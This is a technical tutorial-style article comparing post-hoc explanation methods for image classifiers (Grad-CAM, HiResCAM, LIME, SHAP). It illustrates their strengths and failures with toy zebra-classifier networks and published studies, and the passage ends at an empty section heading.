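# Comparing explanation methods for deep networks: Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and network dissection against concept-based and hierarchical explanations

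## What a post-hoc explanation can be about

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained model behaves without changing the model. Such explanations often explain image classifiers, which assign a label such as "zebra" to a photograph. These classifiers use deep neural networks, which learn millions of numbers in training. A person cannot tell from those numbers why one photograph was labeled a zebra and another a horse.

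Post-hoc explanation methods explain different things. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that count towards a label, LIME and SHAP divide the result among parts of the image, and network dissection identifies what an inner component of the network responds to. Concept-based methods explain a decision by properties such as "striped", and hierarchical methods follow the computation through several layers. Much confused comparison comes from treating these methods as rival answers to one question.

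The alternative to explaining a finished model is to build one with readable parts from the start. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) notes that post-hoc methods are the only choice when the model already exists, and that they do not reduce its accuracy. But nothing guarantees that the network itself uses the terms of the explanation. Building a model with readable parts does not guarantee this either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same checking as any other.

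### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network receives an image as numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is an activation, the number that a part of the network outputs for a given input.

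A filter produces one activation at each position, so its output is a grid, called a feature map or channel. A layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer slides over all of their maps together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's activations as a cube, with position in the image along two sides and the channel along the third. Each cell of the cube is a neuron. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

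Later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns because they combine the results of earlier ones. *Zoom In*, an article about individual neurons and their connections in a real network, describes a circle detector built from curves and a dog-head detector built from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. After the last convolutional layer, the network condenses its maps and computes one number per label, called the class score or logit. A final step converts the scores into probabilities. Many methods explain the class score rather than the probability, because the probability of "zebra" also changes when the score for "horse" changes.

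Much of this vocabulary also applies to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats that list as the counterpart of all the channels at one position of a convolutional layer. But transformers mix information between patches from early on, so the activations at one patch may depend on a distant part of the image.

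### Four small networks

With a real classifier nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has found it. Four toy classifiers avoid the problem. In each of them, detectors in the last convolutional layer deliver three numbers: s for stripes, h for a horse shape and g for grass, each 1 if the property is present in the image and 0 if not. The networks differ only in how they compute the score for "zebra":

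- Network A: 4·ReLU(s + h − 1) + g
- Network B: 4s + g
- Network C: 4h + g
- Network D: 4·ReLU(s − v) + g, where v = ReLU(1 − 2h)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Many networks apply it after each weighted sum. When its inputs are 0 or 1, a network can use ReLU to compute logical operations. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives "x₁ and x₂" as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and "not x" as ReLU(1 − x). Network A contains this "and" as ReLU(s + h − 1), which is 1 only if the image has both stripes and a horse shape.

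Network D reaches the same output through a double negative. Its unit v fires when there is no horse shape, since ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and stays at 0 when there is one, since ReLU(1 − 2) = 0. The score then depends on "stripes and not v". Putting s and 1 − v into the formula for "and" gives s + (1 − v) − 1, which is s − v. The minus sign makes v a blocking unit, which cancels the stripes when it fires. *Visualizing Weights* makes the general point with a comparison to neuroscience, where a map of which neurons connect does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or by how much.

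A zebra standing on grass has s = h = g = 1. Network A computes 4·ReLU(1) + 1 = 5, and B and C both compute 4 + 1 = 5. In D the blocking unit is at 0, so the score is 4·ReLU(1 − 0) + 1 = 5 as well. Other images pull some of the networks apart:

| Image | s | h | g | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Striped deckchair on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
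| Brown horse on grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Grass alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four networks score the zebra highly, but for different reasons. A responds to stripes and a horse shape occurring together. B needs only the stripes and would also score the deckchair highly, while C needs only the shape and would also score the brown horse highly. D responds to stripes unless its blocking unit is on, and the horse shape matters only because it keeps that unit off. The background also contributes a little in all four networks, since every score drops by 1 without grass.

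A and D return the same score on all eight combinations of s, h and g. They would differ only if a detector could return an intermediate value, which the detectors here never do. For example, with stripes, half a horse shape and no grass, A would give 2 and D would give 4.

### The questions that separate the methods

A post-hoc explanation can be about a single prediction (why did this photograph score 5?), a class (what does the network generally use for "zebra"?) or a unit (what makes this channel fire?). Poeta and colleagues sort methods this way. Explanations of one prediction are called "local" and those of the model's overall behaviour "global", though *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats the two as ends of a range, since a global technique can also be applied to a subgroup of the data. Explanations of units are somewhat different because they need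 not involve any class. Network C, for example, has a working stripe detector, but its zebra score does not depend on it, so it would be wrong to conclude from the detector that C recognises zebras by their stripes.

The terms of the explanation matter just as much. They can be pixels, larger regions, units, or concepts. The regions are often superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that a method keeps or removes as a whole. A heatmap, or saliency map, uses colours over the picture to show how important each location is. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes two criticisms of heatmaps. A pixel's meaning depends heavily on the pixels around it, and a heatmap adds up all the channels at each position, so it doesn't show which detector contributed.

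This loss is serious for the zebra because its stripes and horse shape are in the same place. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) shows the same problem in two real face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". Three heatmap methods marked the nose for both, so the maps didn't reveal that the classifiers used different features. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which separates attributes that belong to an object from those that tend to occur alongside it, contains a related ambiguity. One of its heatmaps covers both a cougar and the wires near it, and it is impossible to tell from the map alone which of them the network uses.

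Concepts are meant to supply the missing "what". Informally, a concept is a property that people can recognise in inputs, such as "striped", and that the network may represent. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This definition is deliberately broad and includes both concepts that people specify with labelled examples and concepts that an algorithm discovers inside the network, which someone must then name. It does not require the function to mean anything to a person, so the informal requirement that people can recognise the property is still needed.

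Methods also differ in the operation that produces the explanation. A method can take a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an activation or a pixel changes slightly. It can remove something, which in practice means replacing it with another value, the baseline, and comparing the scores. Or it can match activations to labels, for example by checking whether a channel fires where people have marked stripes. For the stripes in B, the gradient and removal give the same result. A small rise in s raises the score by four times as much, and setting s to 0 lowers the score by 4 points. For the horse shape in D, the results differ. Removing the shape lowers the score by 4 points, because v switches on and cancels the effect of the stripes, but a slight change around h = 1 has no effect, because v stays at 0.

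Gradients and removal both produce attributions, numbers that give each part of the input, or each concept, its share in an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is a narrow task, dividing one prediction into contributions, and that "explanation" covers much else, including examples and rules. Matching to labels does not give a share in any output. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) similarly distinguish methods that compare a unit's activations with a concept from methods that intervene, changing the input or the activation to see what follows. Only an intervention on the stripe channel would show that C does not use it.

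Intervening on a model shows how the model behaves, which is only limited evidence about the world. If covering the grass in an image lowers a classifier's zebra score, the classifier is responding to the grass, even though grass has no bearing on whether an animal is a zebra. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that most attribution methods, including gradient-based ones, measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting these as causal effects requires assumptions that users rarely state.

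### Concepts and steps

Explanations also differ in whether they describe what happens between input and output. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), saliency maps, LIME and SHAP describe how the output depends on the input but not the internal mechanism that computes it. People tend to confuse concept-level explanations with multi-step ones. A concept-level explanation is made up of concepts rather than pixels or regions, while a multi-step explanation identifies intermediate results inside the network and states how each leads to the next.

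An explanation can be concept-level without being multi-step. "Stripes contributed 4 to the zebra score and grass contributed 1" correctly explains network B's output on the zebra using only concepts, but it names no intermediate result. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents the reverse case, an interface in which a user picks a channel, sees which channels in the layer below contributed most to it, and continues downwards. This explanation has several steps, but its parts are channels rather than concepts. The interface shows each channel as a synthetic image that activates it strongly. The article warns against replacing these images with words, because the network it studies has several "floppy ear" detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings.

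Some explanations both name concepts and describe steps of the network's computation. Kim and colleagues, for example, build a graph whose nodes are concepts at different layers and whose edges measure how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. A plain heatmap does neither. Hierarchical explanations can be confusing because their levels may be nested image regions, broader and narrower categories, or network layers. Splitting "animal" into "head" and "legs", for instance, creates levels but doesn't identify any step of the computation.

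The concept-level explanation "The score is high if there are stripes and a horse shape, and grass adds a point" is true of both network A and network D. A multi-step account must also distinguish how the two networks compute the score. In A, the stripes and horse shape jointly switch on a unit, while in D the horse shape switches off a unit that would have blocked the effect of the stripes.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

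Suppose every zebra in a fifth classifier's training images stood on savanna, and the classifier learnt to score "zebra" from the grass alone. A heatmap that coloured the animal would be plausible, because it would match what almost anyone expects, but it would not be faithful, because it would not match what the model computes. A faithful heatmap would colour the grass, and it would look like a malfunction.

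Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluators must keep faithfulness and plausibility apart, and that people's opinion of an explanation measures only plausibility. Someone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's computation, they reason, would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for example when a judge reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had earlier noted that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and need not fall on the object of interest, although it also found that heatmaps became more intuitive as classifiers became more accurate.

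Something similar to the savanna case has happened in medicine. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two models for recognising melanoma, both with an AUC of 85% (a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 50% is chance). In the heatmaps, one of them appeared to rely on the dark corners of the photographs. The dataset was small, which makes reliance on irrelevant features more likely. The paper concludes that a map highlighting a clinically irrelevant region can serve as a warning to ignore the prediction, but a map highlighting the lesion does not yet show that the model has learnt anything clinically meaningful.

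Strict faithfulness may be out of reach in any case. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that somebody can always find an input on which it fails, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment. They also find that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their predictions are the same. Whether the assumption holds for networks A and D depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means only the relation between detector values and scores, A and D use the same reasoning, and a method that distinguishes them is wrong. If it includes the steps in between, the assumption is false, and a method that claims to describe those steps is wrong if it gives the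 same ones for both networks. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merits of the assumption open, but anyone who offers a multi-step explanation is already treating the intermediate steps as part of the reasoning.

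## Grad-CAM: where in the image the evidence lies

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains a class score for one image with a heatmap. It combines two earlier ideas by taking the gradient of the class score and drawing the map from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

### Input gradients and class activation maps

The simplest gradient heatmap is computed on the pixels themselves. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated a deep network's class score as a weighted sum of pixel values for images very close to a given photograph. The weights are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. Each pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of them, ignoring the sign. The map takes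 a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that supplies gradients during training.

Such a map shows only the effect of small changes. Network D needs the horse shape but does not respond to a slight change in it, so a pixel that affects only the shape detector stays dark on the map.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, moved the map to the last convolutional layer. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), needs a network with a particular ending. Global average pooling first reduces each channel to its average over all locations, and the class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. Write f_k(x, y) for the activation of channel k at location (x, y) and w_k for the weight that connects the channel to the class. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

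S = Σ_k w_k Σ_xy f_k(x, y) = Σ_xy [Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)].

The second form only changes the order of addition, but it splits the score by location. The sum in square brackets is the class activation map, and its values add up to the score.

Many networks of the time instead ended in several fully connected layers, where every unit receives every activation of the previous layer. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with pooling and a single final layer, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2% in most cases, but the error of AlexNet, an early image classifier, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%. Even without a loss of accuracy, a map drawn from the rebuilt network would explain that network rather than the original.

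### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild. Where CAM takes its weights from the final layer, Grad-CAM computes them from gradients, which are available whatever the later layers look like. The procedure is:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class score y.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every activation A_k(i, j) in the last convolutional layer, where k is the channel and (i, j) the location.
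3. Average the gradients of each channel over all Z locations. This gives one weight per channel, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
4. At each location, multiply every channel's activation by the channel's weight, add up the results and replace a negative total with 0. The map is L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and lay it over the picture in colour.

On a network that already has CAM's ending, the weights α_k equal w_k up to a constant, so both methods draw the same map.

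Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because it is the deepest layer that still preserves location. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones discard location. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps from progressively earlier layers, the highlighted area matched the object less and less well. Maps from the last convolutional layer are still coarse. In VGG-16, another standard classifier, the grid has only 14 × 14 cells.

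The ReLU in step 4 discards locations that count against the class, which often belong to some other object in the photograph. Without it, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The score y doesn't have to be a class score, and Selvaraju and colleagues also explained captions and answers to questions about images. For a fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

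Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, with the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that passes a signal back through a ReLU only where both the activation and the gradient are positive. Its pictures are sharp, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog they are nearly identical for the two classes. The coarse map restricts the detail to the right animal. For the class "tiger cat", the product highlights the cat's stripes, the kind of detail the zebra example seems to need. However, the sharp lines may come from the photograph more than from the classifier, since guided backpropagation still gives convincing pictures after the network's weights are randomised, a test discussed later.

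### What the map shows for networks A to D

Suppose the last layer's grid has one location for the zebra's body, one for the grass and one for the sky. The stripe and shape channels are both 1 at the body, the grass channel is 1 at the grass, and all other activations are 0. The values s, h and g are the sums of the stripe, shape and grass channels over the grid. Every location in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients over the grid gives that same value.

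| Network | Weight of stripes | Weight of shape | Weight of grass | Map at body | Map at grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

B, C and D get exactly the same map, although B needs only stripes, C needs only the shape and D needs both. The heatmap correctly shows that the evidence lies mostly on the animal. It cannot show whether stripes or shape mattered, because step 4 adds the channels together at each location. For B and C, the weights before that step would show which one mattered, and methods that draw a separate map for each concept use this. For D, even the weights are misleading, because the shape's weight is 0 although D needs the shape.

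Only network A has a value of 8 at the body. Its map adds up to 9 although its score is 5, because stripes and shape are each necessary for the same 4 points and each gets full credit for them. A viewer would hardly notice this, because programs usually rescale a heatmap so that its highest value is 1. Rescaling leaves the grass at an eighth in A and a quarter in the other three, so it looks fainter in A even though it adds one point to the score in all four networks.

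More images help only partly. Only B's map highlights the striped deckchair, and only C's map highlights the brown horse. In both cases A and D sit exactly at the corner of a ReLU, where software normally sets the gradient to 0. But the class scores on these images are enough to separate B and C from the rest. A and D differ only in the 8 and the 4 on the zebra, and those numbers don't reveal a blocking unit.

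### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM mainly by how well it located objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. On VGG-16 with one guess per image, the label or the box was wrong for 56.51% of images with Grad-CAM, compared with 57.20% with CAM and 61.12% with input gradients. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 45.14% compared with 46.41%. However, CAM requires rebuilding the network, and the rebuilt version misclassified 33.40% of the images, compared with 30.38% for the original.

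Two studies with paid online workers followed. In one, 43 workers saw visualisations made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to name the one depicted. The study used 90 image-category pairs and four visualisation methods, and collected nine ratings for each picture. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing between two categories would be right about 50% of the time, so Guided Grad-CAM's gain over chance is modest.

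In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. Workers favored VGG-16 with both methods, giving it an average score of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The study compared only one pair of networks, which is weak evidence for a general claim about trust, and neither study tested the plain Grad-CAM heatmap that most people now use.

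Selvaraju and colleagues also checked the heatmaps against the network's behavior. They masked patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in class score with the heatmaps, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, but it was still low at 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

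A more persuasive case is a classifier that the researchers trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. Its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90% and the heatmaps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes instead. Location was informative here because a face and a stethoscope are in different places, unlike a zebra's stripes and its outline.

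Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, criticise any test that scores an explanation by its overlap with the object, since a network may recognise trains by the tracks. Their criticism applies to the ImageNet results above, which show that Grad-CAM finds objects. Those results would be evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful only if we knew that the network used the objects.

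### The averaging flaw

Draelos and Carin also found a fault in step 3. For example, a network might have a single channel with two locations, and its score might be 2 times the activation at the first location minus 2 times the activation at the second. If the activations are 1 and 0, the score is 2, and all of it comes from the first location. The gradients are +2 and −2, so Grad-CAM averages them to a weight of 0 and produces a blank map.

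Grad-CAM can also highlight a location that has no effect on the network's output. With activations (1, 1) and gradients (2, 0), the average gradient is 1, so the map marks both locations equally, although only the first affects the output. This can happen whenever the later layers treat locations differently, as fully connected layers do.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a realistic version of the second case. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 in which some weights were permanently 0, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. It still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights. They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the bottom 24%. They made half of these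 by pasting photographs together and half with an image generator.

Their measure divides the strength of the map in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the strength of the whole map. On a scale of 0 to 100, a correct map scores 0 and a map spread evenly over the image would score about 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the pasted images and 21.6 on the generated ones. Two variants that use no gradients, ScoreCAM and AblationCAM, scored between 18.5 and 21.0. The fault therefore lies in giving a whole channel a single weight, however that weight is computed.

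To fix this, Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location, then sums over the channels. In the two-location example, this gives the correct map, (2, 0). They prove that for a network with one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, the map shows exactly what each location adds to the score, because these products are the terms that the network sums.

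The proof covers only this kind of network. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map in many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, because these networks end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, which makes the gradients equal across locations. The maps for networks A to D are also unchanged, for the same reason. HiResCAM corrects where the evidence appears, but it still adds the evidence for stripes and shape together.

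Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that HiResCAM scored 0 in their dead zone, but its map was blank over 61% of the image, even though only 24% was unavailable to the network. Each cell in the last layer draws on a much wider area of the image than the patch directly beneath it, but enlarging the grid treats the cell as if it depended on that patch alone. The map therefore left dark some parts of the image that the network was using. Grad-CAM enlarges its grid in the same way, so the edges of its coloured areas are equally unreliable.

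People may nevertheless prefer the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM version larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, workers called Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. HiResCAM is provably exact for the networks in this test, so this is a clear case in which the more plausible map was less faithful.

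*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses neither gradients nor channel weights. It switches locations in the last layer on and off in many combinations and averages each location's effect on the class probability, using the Shapley value (explained in the next section). A location that has no effect on the class probability gets 0. The calculation is much slower, and it still gives one number per location.

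### Vision transformers and recent use

A vision transformer has no convolutional layer to take the map from. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to arrange the patches' lists of activations in a grid that matches each patch's place in the image, and to treat each position in the lists as a channel. Grad-CAM can then proceed as before, but the locations on the map are less reliable because the transformer mixes information between patches.

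The last layer is also a poor choice for standard vision transformers. They classify the image using only the class token, an extra list of activations that belongs to no patch. Near the end of the network, the patches hardly affect the score, so their gradients shrink and the map can go almost blank. Middle layers often give maps that look more plausible, but this doesn't show that the maps reflect the model's computation more faithfully. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 reasonable versions of Grad-CAM for one standard model, which differ in the layer, the place within the layer and the weighting. On a photograph of a terrier, some versions marked the dog, some marked the surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the dog.

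Researchers rarely say which version they used. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. About 58% cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and about 15% justified the adaptation or cited work that did. Unless a paper specifies the version, a reader cannot reproduce the heatmap or rule out that the researchers picked the most convincing one.

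Grad-CAM is still widely used. Some papers in the audit apply it to models that combine images with text, where it can draw a separate map for each word of a caption. Papers often use the maps to support claims that a model is trustworthy. Other papers apply the method well outside ordinary photography. *Through the Static* (2025) uses Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on classifiers that recognise malicious software from programs converted into images. It describes HiResCAM as faithful to the model's decisions in general, a broader claim than Draelos and Carin's proof supports.

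## LIME and SHAP: how much each part contributes

LIME and SHAP divide a model's output into amounts, one for each part of the input. Both switch off parts of the image in many combinations, record the model's output each time and summarise the results as a sum of these amounts. The numbers in a Grad-CAM map, by contrast, need not add up to the score.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For an image, the steps are:

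1. Cut the image into d superpixels.
2. Draw many random masks. A mask z is a list of d ones and zeros, in which 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 replaces it with a baseline, such as plain grey.
3. Build the image that each mask describes and record the model's output f(z).
4. Give each mask the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the mask and the full image (all ones), and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
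5. Fit a linear surrogate g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d by making Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, with only a few superpixels allowed a coefficient other than 0.

The coefficient β_i is the attribution of superpixel i. To keep the surrogate sparse, Ribeiro and colleagues choose K superpixels with lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to 0, and then refit the surrogate using only those K. With K = 10, they explained why Google's Inception network had labeled an acoustic guitar as an electric one. The highlighted superpixels showed the fretboard. Explaining one prediction took about ten minutes.

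The LIME software differs from this recipe in several details, described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). It draws 1,000 masks by default, keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 and fills the removed ones with their own average colour. It measures distance by the angle between masks (cosine distance), with a width of 0.25. Instead of lasso, it uses ridge regression, which shrinks large coefficients but does not set them to 0. It usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

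The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. Before seeing them, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 of them trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

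In a separate test on text classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any review, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. But images don't come already divided into parts the way text is divided into words, so someone has to decide how to divide them.

### The choice of regions

LIME can only assign importance to the regions it is given. Its default segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so it works better on plain surfaces than on patterned ones. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which presents a tool for drawing the regions by hand, gives zebra stripes as an example of a pattern that disrupts the segmentation.

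The default baseline, which fills each superpixel with its average colour, makes this worse. If every white stripe and every black stripe is its own superpixel, filling one barely changes the picture, so the zebra score hardly changes and each stripe gets an attribution near 0. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for LIME's attributions implies more generally that a region can strongly affect the model's output and still get almost no attribution if its replacement looks like the original.

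In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of segmentation affects LIME's explanations of a scanned-document classifier. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same pages and scored how closely the runs agreed in ranking the regions, where 1 means identical rankings. The score was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC (another superpixel algorithm), 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text and 0.975 with a plain 4 × 4 grid.

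The grid does better mostly because 16 coefficients are easier to estimate than hundreds. Agreement fell again as the researchers made the grid finer, and a stable explanation based on large squares may still be uninformative.

Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal the class, and earlier work had shown that classifiers use them. In Telnoff and colleagues' sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked the code in the top five regions on only 5, and on the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39. The SLIC regions had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation is part of the explanation method.

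### Shapley values

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a sum that several players earn together. The method requires knowing how much each combination of players would have earned without the others. It adds the players one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in earnings, and averages each player's credit over all possible orders. For an image, the players are regions and the sum is the class score.

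Write F for the set of all M players and f(S) for the score when only the players in S are present. The Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The last bracket is the difference i makes when it joins S. The factor in front is the share of orderings in which the players before i are exactly those in S.

Four properties single out this division, as Zheng and colleagues set out for their Shapley-based heatmaps:

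- Null player: a player that never changes the score gets 0.
- Symmetry: two players with interchangeable roles get the same amount.
- Linearity: if the score is a weighted sum of two functions, the attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each function.
- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no players.

Efficiency is the property that this comparison calls additivity. Grad-CAM lacks it.

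Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and LIME into one framework, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They noticed that LIME and several other methods all produce a sum of the form φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements for such a sum. The sum must equal the model's output on the actual input (local accuracy). Any part already absent from the input must get an attribution of 0 (missingness). If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much in every combination, that part's attribution must not decrease (consistency).

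The theorem determines which sum to use, but it does not show that a sum describes the model well. In an example from Lundberg and Lee's user study, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of ½·5 + ½·(2 − 5) = 1. People who knew the rule gave answers closer to SHAP's than to LIME's, so the division seems fair to them. But a reader who saw only "fever 1, cough 1" would conclude that a second symptom raises the score, when it lowers it from 5 to 2.

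### Approximating Shapley values

An image with 60 regions has about 10¹⁸ masks, so nobody computes the formula exactly. Kernel SHAP turns the problem into the same kind of regression that LIME uses. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit over all masks returns exact Shapley values if there is no penalty on the coefficients and the weights are

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ],

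where |z| is the number of parts switched on and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. LIME's weights shrink steadily as more regions disappear. These are large for masks that are nearly full and for masks that are nearly empty. For the completely full and completely empty masks the formula divides by 0 and the weight is infinite, so the fitted sum has to match the model exactly at both ends. That is where additivity comes from. In practice Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of masks, so the individual values are estimates.

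Deep SHAP is faster, but it needs access to the network's internals. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that runs the network on the image and on a reference input, then passes the difference in output back through the layers. At each unit, the change in output divided by the change in input gives a multiplier, and chaining these multipliers gives each input its share of the difference. Deep SHAP computes the multipliers from the Shapley values of small components, such as a single ReLU, which have exact formulas. Chaining them treats the network as linear between the reference and the image, so the shares for the whole network are approximate.

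The SHAP software library recommends neither of these for ordinary photographs. Its tutorial *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* uses an explainer that switches nested blocks of the image on and off and computes Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for grouped players (discussed with hierarchies of regions). The explainer fills removed blocks by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into the gap. The tutorial allows 500 evaluations of the model, whereas Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 to explain small handwritten digits. The software carries a warning that the Partition explainer is "still in an alpha state". Papers can therefore use "SHAP values" for the results of quite different calculations.

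### Body and grass as the two regions

For the zebra on grass, take the animal's body and the grass as the two regions, with a baseline that erases stripes, shape and grass completely. Network A scores 5 with both regions, 4 with the body alone, 1 with the grass alone and 0 with neither. B, C and D produce the same four numbers. In each network the score is therefore

f = 4·body + grass.

The Shapley values are 4 for the body and 1 for the grass, since each region adds the same amount whichever comes first. LIME also returns (4, 1), because a linear surrogate can reproduce a linear function without error, whatever the weights. (This ignores the small distortion from a penalty on large coefficients, and it explains the class score, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues explained the probability.)

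These numbers are in points of the score and add up to it, unlike Grad-CAM's 8 and 1 for network A. But they are the same for all four networks. Every mask that hides the body hides both its stripes and its shape, so no way of weighting or sampling these masks could distinguish the networks.

### Stripes and shape in different regions

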